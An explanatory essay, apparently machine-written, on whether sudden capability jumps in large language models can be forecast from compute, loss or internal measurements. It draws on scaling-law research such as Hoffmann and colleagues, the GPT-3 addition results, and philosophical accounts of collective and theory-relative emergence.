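# Whether sudden capability jumps in neural networks can be predicted from lower-level training quantities

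## What is a sudden capability jump, and what might predict it?

A capability is something a neural network can do, defined by a specific task, prompt and scoring rule. One example is adding two three-digit numbers after a few worked examples, with credit only for the exact sum. A capability jump is a large rise in a capability over a small change in model size or training length, or from one released model to the next. Researchers have reported dozens of jumps in large language models, the networks that produce the text in chatbots. The reports are puzzling because training works directly on the model's average error in predicting text, which usually falls smoothly and follows a short formula quite well.

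Advance warning of a sudden capability jump would be useful. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a sudden ability to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities would be harder to handle than a more predictable improvement. The warning might come from a lower-level quantity, meaning anything measurable below the level of task performance, such as the amount of training computation, the number of parameters, the amount of data, the training error, or a measurement inside the network.

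### Training a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random. A training algorithm feeds the network examples and nudges each parameter in whatever direction makes the desired output a little more probable. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, which developers cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the desired output is the next token. Programmers choose the network's structure and the training algorithm, but they don't write in the rules of grammar or arithmetic, and they find out afterwards what the trained network can do.

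Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a network. For a standard "dense" language model, which uses every parameter to process every token, it is about six times the number of parameters N times the number of training tokens D, or C ≈ 6ND. For each token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations.

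The rule is a good approximation. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a fuller count for six model sizes, and the two never differed by more than 10%.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model only predicts the next token. Pretraining loss measures how well it does this. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all the tokens in a text. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in seven.

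Post-training is any training after pretraining. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on tasks written as instructions, and reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. This stage has become more important. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), has a full section on "reasoning models", which developers build by adding reinforcement learning after pretraining and extra search when the model answers.

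### The scaling law for loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data or compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Text is partly unpredictable even to an ideal reader, so E should equal the inherent randomness (the entropy) of the text. A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the penalty for having trained on a finite amount of text, and it shrinks as the data grows. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, with exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data.

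DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with similar amounts of compute. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their analysis, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a penalty of about 0.05 for size and 0.25 for data, compared with 0.08 and 0.16 for Chinchilla. The totals are 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, so the smaller model should predict text slightly better. Chinchilla also beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The formula doesn't predict that margin, because it estimates average next-token loss and has no term for performance on particular tasks.

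The formula remains in use; *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) takes it as one of the standard forms to recover.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue that a model's average loss can fall smoothly while one ability jumps because any one task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts. They compare this to daily weather, which varies much more than seasonal averages do. For example, if one training token in a million were the answer to a three-digit sum (an invented proportion), a model that went from giving those answers a probability of 1% to giving them 80% would lower its average loss by about 0.000004, which is too little to see on a loss curve.

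### Three-digit addition and the first reports

The debate about jumps took its present form from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper adds that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted such an ability, and that performance typically stays near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. Philosophers use "emergence" in more than one sense; the paper takes its general idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

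Three-digit addition is the standard example. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers gave models of several sizes 2,000 random problems, with a few solved examples in the prompt, and counted only exactly correct answers. The figures below are from Ganguli and colleagues' summary of the results. The last column adds the loss given by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for a model of each size after 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula's constants to different text, so only the differences between rows are meaningful.

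| Parameters | Correct three-digit additions | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 billion | under 1% | 2.13 |
| 13 billion | 8% | 2.09 |
| 175 billion | 80% | 2.00 |

The large model had not simply memorised the sums. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for the 2,000 test problems and found 17. The model's wrong answers often looked like calculation mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit.

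Wei and colleagues collected many more cases. LaMDA, a Google model, showed the same pattern on a set of arithmetic tasks, but at 68 billion parameters. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, no model they examined beat guessing in the one-shot setting (one solved example in the prompt) until PaLM, another Google model, reached 540 billion parameters. The abilities on their full list, which includes special prompting and fine-tuning techniques as well as plain tasks, first appear at scales from about 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^24 training operations. Berti and colleagues count 137 abilities in the catalogue.

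The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the rise from 8% to 80% happened somewhere within a thirteenfold increase in size. If the family had included models with 40 and 90 billion parameters, the rise might have looked gradual. Jumps described as sudden also vary widely in size. Ganguli and colleagues use "abrupt" for a gain from 6% to 13% on a programming test, which came when the model doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude.

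Scores also depend on the prompt. The same 175-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% when given several solved examples and 65.5% when given one. A later objection, which *Emergent Abilities* partly anticipated, is that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of the jumps.

Wei and colleagues note that the scale at which an ability appears can change. On 14 tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did about as well as chance, while PaLM with 62 billion did better than chance with less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and a different architecture may explain the difference.

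Language models have since become much better at addition. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested three pretrained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with no instruction tuning. Given one solved example in the prompt, the models got between 98.5% and 100% of three-digit additions right. The problems involved no carrying, which makes them easier than GPT-3's, but a model of that size from the GPT-3 family could barely do three-digit addition.

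The threshold has clearly dropped in parameters but may have dropped much less in compute, because small models now train on far more text. The first 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, for instance, trained on 2 to 2.5 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is around 10^23 operations, roughly four times what the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 used.

The 2022 evidence is best read as the start of a debate, and its table of thresholds as a record of particular models under particular prompts. The work is still influential. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of it, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the reported jumps alongside the objection about scoring.

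### Three axes on which a jump can appear

Reports of jumps concern different kinds of graph, and treating these graphs as one kind causes a good deal of confusion.

Wei and colleagues plot performance against model scale. Each point is a separate, fully trained network, and the jump lies between one network and a larger one. Where the jump appears can depend on how scale is measured. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used about the same training compute, so an ability that seems to appear early when plotted against parameters may appear at the usual point when plotted against compute. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure captures all of scale.

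Other researchers test a single network repeatedly as it trains, so the jump is between earlier and later states of the same parameters. Ganguli and colleagues mention this kind of jump in a footnote as a related but separate observation. The best-known examples, called "grokking", come from small networks trained on algorithmic tasks.

The public mostly sees successive model releases, which may differ in size, data, architecture, post-training and recommended prompts all at once. *Emergence* notes that the public release of ChatGPT surprised even researchers, some of whom had thought its abilities were a decade away or impossible. A jump of this kind can occur without an increase in scale. Wei and colleagues cite InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose post-training was enough for human raters to prefer it to much larger models.

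An ability that jumps during training may not jump with model size or between releases. Suppose each model in a family learns addition abruptly during training, and larger models learn it sooner. If every run is long enough, all the finished models can add, and the graph of ability against model size is flat. If the developer stops all the runs early, only the larger models can add, and the graph rises sharply at a size that depends on when the runs stopped. An ability can also grow steadily within every run but seem to jump between two releases because the developer published nothing in between. Discovering what happens inside one network at the moment of a jump therefore does not explain a gap between two products without a further argument connecting them.

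### From compute to score

Predicting a model's score from its training compute involves three steps, and the prediction can fail at each one. First, the amount of compute and its division between parameters and data roughly determine the average loss. Second, a model with a lower average loss tends to assign a higher probability to the correct answer to a given question. Third, a scoring rule converts that probability into a score.

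A forecast can fail even at the link that looks safest, the one between compute and loss. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in the relation between compute and the best achievable loss, so fits to small models and fits to larger ones lead to different projections. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well their formula extrapolates from low-compute runs to high-compute ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. A forecast that starts from compute therefore has some error even before it is used to predict performance on a task.

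Going from average loss to the probability of a particular correct answer is a bigger step, because the average covers a whole body of text and the answer is a small part of it. The invented figures for addition above show that two models with practically the same average loss could differ enormously on sums. Post-training complicates the link further, since it can change the probabilities of answers after the pretraining loss is fixed.

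Researchers have most closely studied the step from a model's probabilities to its benchmark score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely performance on individual questions tracked compute, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They began with the log probability the model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they recalculated the probability relative to the other answer choices, that share fell to about 40%. Marking each question right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

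Accuracy on a multiple-choice test is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong option 0.05, and a larger model gives them 0.20 and 0.25. The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability, but its score on the question drops from one to zero. Predicting accuracy from probabilities involves different difficulties in a task like addition, where the model must produce every digit itself.

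### Explaining a jump and forecasting it

Researchers can explain a jump after it happens by finding a mechanism or a better measurement that would have led them to expect it. A forecast, by contrast, must be recorded beforehand for a stated task, prompt and scoring rule, and it can turn out wrong. CSET points out that researchers devised the smoother scoring rules that made some famous jumps disappear only after they knew where the jumps were, so it remained open whether anyone could have used those rules in advance.

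A reasonable explanation for a model's failure can still lead to a wrong forecast. When GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later passed the test with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute, so anyone who had relied on that explanation to predict that more scale would not help would have been wrong.

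Forecasts can also cover different things, including whether an ability will appear, when it will appear, and how large the rise will be. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 could test GPT-3's smaller relatives but not the largest model. The models with up to 6 billion parameters all got under 1% of the sums right, so a straight extrapolation from them would predict no jump. The 8% score at 13 billion is a reason to think that the ability is on its way, so the forecaster might now be able to say *whether* it will appear. That score is a poor guide to *when*, meaning the number of parameters at which the model would get half the sums right. It is a worse guide to *how large* the rise would be at 175 billion, where 30% would have seemed no less plausible than 80%. Knowing only whether an ability will appear can help a developer decide which dangerous abilities to test for, but a developer who must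 have safeguards ready before a particular training run needs to know when, with enough lead time to act.

Wei and colleagues conjectured, for example, that a task with many sequential steps may require a network with many layers, but they acknowledged that their analyses did not fully explain why abilities emerge or show how to predict emergence. They also identified dozens of tasks that no model could yet do as prime candidates for future emergence, a loose forecast that did not specify the scale at which models would succeed. CSET notes that nobody can predict a capability that they did not think to measure.

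## Which two kinds of emergence are at issue?

Wei and colleagues' definition of an emergent ability combines two ideas. The first, which *Emergence* quotes from Anderson as the heart of the definition, is that quantitative changes in a system lead to qualitative changes in its behaviour. The second is that the ability can't be predicted from smaller models. The first idea describes the network, while the second depends on the prediction method and the information available to whoever uses it. A better method could therefore make the ability predictable even if the network stayed the same.

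Collective emergence occurs when a whole has a property that arises from nonlinear interaction among its parts rather than from the sum of their separate contributions. Theory-relative emergence occurs when a property cannot be derived from a stated theory of the lower level and stated information. Philosophers have long worked on both ideas under other names. Collective emergence includes John Stuart Mill's "heteropathic laws", William Wimsatt's failures of "aggregativity" and Mark Bedau's "weak emergence". Theory-relative emergence includes Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's emergence "relatively to a theory" and Robert Rosen and Peter Cariani's "emergence-relative-to-a-model".

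### Wholes that are not sums

If two people push a cart in the same direction, the force on the cart is the sum of the two pushes. In 1843, Mill called laws under which effects add up in this way homopathic. He thought living things also obey heteropathic laws, under which the joint effect of several causes is not the sum of their separate effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, Mill held that heteropathic laws supplement the basic laws of physics without overriding them.

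In 1994, the philosopher of science Wimsatt set out conditions for a property of a whole to be a mere sum, or "aggregative". Roughly, a property is aggregative if it stays the same when someone swaps or rearranges the parts, or takes the whole apart and reassembles it, and if it grows in proportion as parts are added. The weight of a heap of identical bricks meets all the conditions. Wimsatt counts a property as emergent to the extent that it fails them.

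Neural networks fail them almost everywhere. A toy network might multiply its input by one parameter and then by a second, with both parameters starting at zero. Raising either parameter alone to 1 leaves the output at zero, but raising both to 1 makes the output equal to the input. The separate effects add up to zero, so the whole change in output comes from raising the parameters together. A large language model chains many layers of such multiplications, with further nonlinear steps in between.

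Nearly everything a language model can do is collectively emergent in Wimsatt's broad sense, including abilities that improve gradually as models grow. Showing that an ability comes from nonlinear interaction therefore doesn't explain why it appeared suddenly.

People who cite Anderson's essay interpret it differently. Berti and colleagues read him as claiming that new properties arise at each level of complexity, and that studying single components is not enough to understand them. They find the same idea in the work of the physicist John Hopfield, who proposed that useful computation could arise as a collective property of many simple, equivalent neurons. Neither Anderson's claim, on this reading, nor Hopfield's requires the new property to appear abruptly.

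Bedau gives the most exact account in this family in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. He starts from "nominal" emergence, in which a whole has a kind of property that its parts cannot have. Being a circle is a nominally emergent property of a set of points, because a single point has no shape. But anyone who knows that the points all lie at the same distance from a centre can infer that they form a circle. To exclude such easy inferences, Bedau calls a nominally emergent property weakly emergent if it can be derived from all the small-scale facts about the system, but only by simulation, which means applying the small-scale rules to every part, one step after another. The small-scale facts include the rules, the state and position of every part, anything that enters from outside, and the outcomes of any chance events.

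His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of square cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, throws out debris in all directions for a long time. It stops growing after 1,103 steps, and Bedau knows of no way to discover this except to run all the steps. He contrasts it with a grid he calls All Life, in which every cell becomes alive at the next step regardless of its neighbours, so we can tell how it will look in a thousand steps without running it.

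Under Bedau's definition, whether a property is weakly emergent depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones people have found, so the definition is not theory-relative. If someone discovered a short formula for the R pentomino's fate, Bedau would conclude that the property had never been weakly emergent. Faster computers would not change a property's status either, because even an unlimited calculator would have to go through the same steps. Bedau does allow for degrees, with some properties derivable by a short cut in principle but not in practice.

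### Properties that a theory does not yield

In 1925 the British philosopher C. D. Broad argued that some properties of wholes cannot be deduced, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts on their own or in other combinations. He thought chemists could learn the chemical properties of silver chloride only by studying samples of it.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, rejected the idea of absolute unpredictability. A good enough theory can predict something that nobody has ever seen, and they gave the example of Dmitri Mendeleev, who in 1871 used regularities among the known chemical elements to predict a new one, along with several of its properties and those of some of its compounds. Chemists discovered the element, germanium, in 1886.

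Their alternative makes emergence relative to three things. A characteristic of an object is emergent relative to a theory T, a part relation Pt and a class of attributes G if nobody can use T to deduce the characteristic from a description of the object's parts in terms of G. Each of these needs stating because each can change the answer:

- The part relation fixes what counts as a part. The volume of a brick wall follows by addition from the volumes of its bricks, but not from the volumes of its molecules.
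- The class of attributes fixes what the forecaster knows about the parts. Three 1.5-volt batteries give 4.5 volts when connected end to end and 1.5 volts when connected side by side, so the individual voltages do not determine the total without a description of the wiring.
- The theory supplies the laws. If pieces of copper and zinc stand in sulphuric acid with a wire between them, a current flows through the wire. Someone whose theory covers batteries can predict the current, and someone without such a theory cannot, however much they know about copper and zinc.

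The attributes of the parts must be limited in some way, or nothing is ever emergent. Hempel and Oppenheim credit Kurt Grelling with noticing that hydrogen has the property of forming a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen. If that counts as an attribute of hydrogen, the transparency of water follows trivially. Similarly, a neural network's ability to add would follow trivially if "belongs to a network that can add" counted as an attribute of a parameter.

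Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that emergence reflects the scope of knowledge at a given time, and that what is emergent today "may lose its emergent status tomorrow". Under Bedau's notion, by contrast, a discovery changes only what people believe to be emergent.

A theory of small parts often has no term for the property of interest, as the mechanics of molecules has none for temperature. In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel dealt with this by adding bridge laws, which connect the terms of one theory with those of another. The standard bridge law for gases connects temperature with the average kinetic energy of the molecules. With enough such laws, a physicist can deduce the higher-level theory from the lower-level one, and Nagel called this deduction reduction. A rule that converts a language model's loss into its accuracy on a task would serve as a bridge law.

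On Rosen and Cariani's view, emergence depends on an observer's model of a system. *Detection and emergence* (Bonabeau and Dessalles, 1997) divides the process into three periods. The model first predicts the system correctly, then the system departs from the prediction, and finally the observer finds a new model that works. The emergence is "syntactic" if the observer finds a new relationship among the quantities already in the model, and "semantic" if the observer has to start measuring something new. Someone who had extrapolated from smaller versions of GPT-3 to predict its performance on three-digit addition would have needed one of these two changes. They could have fitted a curve of a different shape to the same scores (syntactic) or measured something else, such as the probability that each version gave to the correct digits (semantic).

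Bonabeau and Dessalles go further and try to define all emergence relative to an observer. In their definition, emergence occurs when a new "detector" becomes active and makes the system simpler to describe, and they conclude that nothing would emerge without human observers and their concepts. This unifies the literature but obscures the difference between what a system does and what someone could have foreseen. The R pentomino stops growing at step 1,103 whether or not anybody has a concept for it, and a theory of emergence should be able to separate that fact from facts about who could have predicted it.

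### Why neither kind implies the other

Two simple cases show that the kinds are independent. The first is a "blinker" in the Game of Life, a vertical row of three living cells. The end cells each have one living neighbour, so they die. The middle cell has two, so it survives, and the dead cells to its left and right each have three, so they come alive. The row is now horizontal. The next step makes it vertical again, and the cycle repeats forever. A living cell on its own dies at once, so adding up what the three cells would do separately gives an empty grid, and the blinking comes entirely from interaction between cells.

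The second case is the weight of a water molecule. A hydrogen atom weighs about 1 atomic mass unit and an oxygen atom about 16, so the molecule, with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, weighs about 18. Apart from a tiny relativistic correction, this is the sum of the atoms' weights. But as Hempel and Oppenheim observe, even this result depends on a law relating a molecule's weight to the weights of its atoms, and we know only from experience that the law is addition.

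| | The stated theory does not yield it | The stated theory yields it |
|---|---|---|
| **Collective** | The blinker's behaviour, given the rules of the Game of Life and the fact that three cells are alive, but not their positions. Three scattered cells die out, three in an L-shape become a fixed square, and three in a row blink. | The blinker's behaviour, given the rules and the positions of the three cells. The deduction takes a few lines. |
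| **Not collective** | The weight of a water molecule, given the weights of its atoms but no law for combining them. | The weight of a water molecule, given the weights of its atoms and the addition law: 1 + 1 + 16 = 18. |

Moving across a row changes the forecaster's theory or information but not the system, while moving down a column changes the system. So showing that a network's ability depends on many interacting parameters does not show whether a forecaster could have derived it.

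Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, defends the top right-hand cell in more general terms. He takes emergence to be behaviour that is novel and robust compared with, for instance, the behaviour of a system's parts. "Robust" means that it stays the same under various assumptions about the parts. He takes reduction to be deduction with the help of bridge laws, much as Nagel did. Many philosophers treat emergence and reduction as opposites, and Butterfield admits it is puzzling how anyone could deduce something new, since a valid deduction adds no content to its premises. He answers that the conclusion can be new compared with what holds for the parts, or for small systems, even though it follows from the theory as a whole. His main examples come from physics and involve taking a limit, such as letting the number of parts go to infinity, where behaviour can appear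 that no finite system shows.

A critic can reply that a proper reduction must do more than deduce, for example by also explaining, and that some versions of this requirement rule out novelty from the start. Butterfield regards this as largely a choice of words, because the achievement is the deduction, whatever people call it. He seems right about forecasting, because a developer who could deduce next year's abilities would not care whether the deduction met a stricter definition of reduction. But he argues only that emergence and reduction are logically independent, meaning that all four combinations of having and lacking them are possible. This leaves open which combinations are common in practice, in physics or in neural networks.

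### A test for a higher-level description

Words like "novel" and "surprising" depend on who is doing the judging. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, try to replace them with a test. They start with a detailed state a and a rule E_micro that carries it forward in time. A coarse-graining F turns the detailed state into a description with fewer variables, by treating many detailed states as one. A higher-level theory has its own rule, E_macro, which works on the coarse description alone. The higher-level theory emerges from the detailed one if

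F(E_micro(a)) = E_macro(F(a))

In other words, running the detailed system and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and then running the summary.

For example, suppose a pipe joins two identical water tanks, and each minute a tenth of the difference in level passes from the fuller tank to the emptier one. The summary is the average water level. Levels of 1 and 3 become 1.2 and 2.8, so the average stays at 2. The rule "the average stays the same" passes the test for every pair of levels.

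Now suppose there is no pipe and each tank leaks, losing a tenth of the square of its level each minute. After a minute, levels of 1 and 3 fall to 0.9 and 2.1, which average 1.5. Levels of 2 and 2 both fall to 1.6. The two pairs began with the same average and ended with different ones, so no rule that uses only the average can predict both results. The average still summarizes the current levels, but it omits the difference between the tanks, which affects how the average changes.

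Carroll and Parola also require F to stay the same over time, since otherwise anyone could adjust it to make the test come out right. They allow the match to be approximate and to hold only in a restricted range of circumstances. They stress that success is unusual, because throwing away detail normally ruins prediction. Training loss summarises billions of parameters in one number, and it passes a test of this kind if models with the same loss go on to show the same abilities.

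They then sort emergence into types:

| Type | How the levels are related | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The test holds; the lower level need not have separate parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| 1a, direct | Each large-scale part consists of particular neighbouring small parts, and a short formula connects the levels | The density and pressure of a fluid from its molecules |
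| 1b, incompressible | As in 1a, but the connection is little shorter than a full list of cases | Moving patterns called gliders in the Game of Life |
| 2, nonlocal | Large-scale quantities depend on parts scattered through the system | A treaty, in a theory of international relations |
| 3, augmented | The large-scale theory contains variables that the small-scale state does not fix | Some theories of consciousness |

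The distinction between 1a and 1b replaces surprise as a criterion. People tend to find a large-scale behaviour unsurprising when a short formula connects it to the parts, and surprising when the connection has to be spelled out case by case. The length of the shortest description is a fact about the connection itself, although in general nobody can compute it exactly. An ability that depended on parameters spread over many layers of a network, with no short formula to pick them out, would combine Type 2 with the incompressible kind.

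### Three theories a forecaster might hold

A claim that a jump was "unpredictable" is incomplete without the theory and the information from which it could not be predicted. Three theories cover most of what forecasters use for language models.

The first theory connects compute with loss through a scaling law, like the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, whose inputs are the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Every jump on a particular task is trivially emergent relative to this theory, because the theory has no term for any task. Hempel and Oppenheim met the same problem in biology. If the laws of physics and chemistry contain no biological terms, then trivially nobody can deduce biological facts from them. They therefore proposed adding all the known laws that connect the two levels before asking whether life is emergent.

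That addition gives the second theory, the scaling law for loss plus a bridge law from loss to the score on a stated task. A forecaster has to fit the bridge law to existing models. Whether a jump is emergent relative to this theory can differ from task to task and can change as more models become available for fitting. It also depends on how much error the forecaster will accept. Hempel and Oppenheim dealt only with exact laws, from which a conclusion either follows or does not, but a fitted curve gives an estimate. If the curve predicts 75% for a model that then scores 80%, the forecaster has derived the result to within ten percentage points but not to within two.

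The third theory consists of the complete training program, all the training data, and the seed, which is the number that fixes the run's random choices. Anyone who has these can derive the finished network's score by running the program and testing the result, so no jump is emergent relative to this theory. But unless a shorter derivation exists, deriving the score means doing the training run itself, so the derivation is of little use as a warning.

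The rise in three-digit addition accuracy between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was therefore emergent relative to the first theory but not the third. These claims are consistent, just as the blinker's behaviour can be derived from the positions of the cells but not from their number. Most of the practical dispute concerns versions of the second theory, or theories that add measurements from inside the network.

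Hempel and Oppenheim also held that an explanation of an event is fully adequate only if it could have been used to predict the event, had it been considered in time. They would not accept a burst tyre as a full explanation of why a car overturned, since many cars with burst tyres stay upright and the explanation leaves out the laws and conditions that made the difference. Many explanations of capability jumps would fail this strict standard. For example, "the model became large enough" also leaves out the laws and conditions needed to predict the jump.

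### Why strong emergence is unnecessary here

Strong emergence is the claim that a whole has powers that do not follow, even in principle, from its parts and the laws that govern them. Carroll and Parola's Type 3 is a version of it. If abilities in neural networks were strongly emergent, even the third theory would fail, and someone with the program, the data and the seed could run everything correctly and still predict the wrong abilities.

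Carroll and Parola explain why this is hard to make sense of. Suppose a theory correctly describes how the parts behave, and the whole consists of those parts. The theory then predicts how the whole behaves. If the prediction is right, the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts. If it is wrong, the obvious conclusion is that the theory of the parts was mistaken or incomplete. Their Type 3 describes a way out, in which extra variables affect behaviour only when very many parts interact, so experiments on a few parts would never reveal them. They see no reason to believe this about physics, but accept that it is logically possible, because nobody has checked every electron in a human brain against quantum theory.

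For a training run even that possibility is remote. The small-scale rule is a written program, and at each step the computer uses it to calculate every parameter's new value from the old values and the next batch of data. An extra variable of the kind Type 3 needs would have to change a parameter without going through that calculation, and engineers would treat such a change as a hardware fault. Two runs with the same seed can diverge slightly, because chips may add long lists of numbers in different orders and round the results differently. But Bedau includes small-scale events of this sort among the facts from which a derivation starts. This argument concerns scores on tasks, which depend only on the tokens that the program outputs. It doesn't settle whether a network could be conscious, and philosophers invoke strong emergence most often when discussing consciousness.

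### Is an abrupt improvement enough?

Some complexity scientists think that most talk of emergence in language models misuses the word. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that abruptness does not make something emergent. A fluid emerges from its molecules because an engineer can predict its flow from a few quantities, such as pressure and total mass, and ignore the individual molecules. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden. They read Anderson's "more is different" the same way, to mean that new variables and new large-scale rules become available when there is more of something.

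They therefore ask for evidence from inside the network. An ability should count as emergent only if researchers can identify a coarse-grained internal description, with far fewer variables than the network has parameters, that explains and predicts the behaviour without reference to the individual parameters. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- the system acquires a new organisation as it gains more parts;
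- it changes rapidly at a critical point, in a way that calls for a new description;
- it uses compressed internal representations;
- it discovers a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- it can use what it acquired on one task to solve different ones.

A rapid change appears on the list, but only when a new organisation comes with it.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as gases and crystals, simple and nearly identical parts follow simple rules, and complex behaviour results without anyone designing or training the parts to produce it. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of the complexity comes from a rich environment, and learning adjusts each part individually. If a language model can add because training on a vast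 amount of text has in effect programmed it to add, they would hardly call the ability emergent. They do accept that knowledge-in systems can show emergence. Their examples include flocks of birds, in which each bird follows simple rules about its neighbours and the flock avoids obstacles as a unit. But they argue that the outward behaviour of a knowledge-in system is never enough on its own to establish emergence.

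Their clearest example is a program that lacks its final control loop. Code for long addition, for instance, might handle one column correctly, including the carry, but have no instruction to move on to the next. It would fail every three-digit sum. Adding the missing loop would raise its score from 0% to 100%, but nobody would call this emergence.

Krakauer and colleagues judge the existing evidence for language models to be provocative but incomplete. The case they take most seriously does not involve a jump in scale. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. A later study suggested that this representation was closer to a large collection of separate rules of thumb, which would make it much less compact than it first appeared. Krakauer and colleagues add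 that there was only weak evidence that the network used the representation to choose legal moves.

Researchers who use the machine-learning definition can reasonably reply that they are asking about something else. Jason Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* includes among its reasons to care about these abilities that they are hard to predict from smaller models' scaling curves and that nobody who trains a language model specifies them. CSET describes the machine-learning sense of the word as related to the one in complex-systems research but distinct from it. The example of the program with the missing loop also supports these researchers. A developer who could see only the test scores would have watched the system fail every sum, with no warning that one more piece would make it succeed at all of them. If the ability were dangerous, the developer would need that warning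 whether or not a physicist would call the change emergent.

This reply still holds even though a different scoring rule can make a jump look gradual. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the best-known argument of that kind does not explain how to predict which measures of performance will improve abruptly, or when. She was using the theory-relative sense when she said, "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable."

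The reply works less well for Wei's point about what trainers specify. Internet text contains sums with their answers, and a model has to get them right to predict such text well. Training therefore rewards correct addition, even though nobody made it an explicit goal. This puts addition between the voltage of quartz, which nothing selected for, and the functions of a pocket calculator, which engineers built in one by one. Krakauer and colleagues are also right that a graph of scores against scale cannot show a reorganisation inside the network. If Wei and colleagues meant Anderson's idea in full, they were claiming more than their graphs could support.

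The two sides disagree more about what "emergence" means than about any fact, but the internal evidence that Krakauer and colleagues ask for would also help a forecaster. If the developer in the example could look inside the program and see that it could already add a single column and carry, a score of zero on three-digit sums would no longer be reassuring.

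## Does either kind make jumps unpredictable in principle?

A weakly emergent property, in Bedau's sense, has no derivation except by simulation. For neural networks this suggests a short argument:

1. A network's abilities are weakly emergent from its starting parameters, its data and its training rule.
2. The only way to derive them is therefore to work through every step of training.
3. Working through every step of training is the same as training the network.
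4. So nobody can know what a network will be able to do before someone has trained it.

The argument doesn't depend on the shape of a curve, so it applies to abilities that grow slowly as well as those that jump. It also seems to apply to the loss, which is just as much a product of all those steps. Yet researchers can use Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to estimate a model's loss from its size and the amount of data, without training it, so the argument must be too strong somewhere.

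The first premise is unproven. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the fastest way to learn its state after a million steps is to run all million steps, and Bedau treats this as the same thing as weak emergence. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) proposed a formal definition of irreducibility and proved that if a process meets it, no method can compute the nth state faster than simulation. A separate proof is needed to show that a particular process is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied 256 very simple cellular automata and knew of such a proof for only one. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík extends Bedau's idea to neural networks only as a hypothesis, in a paper discussed below.

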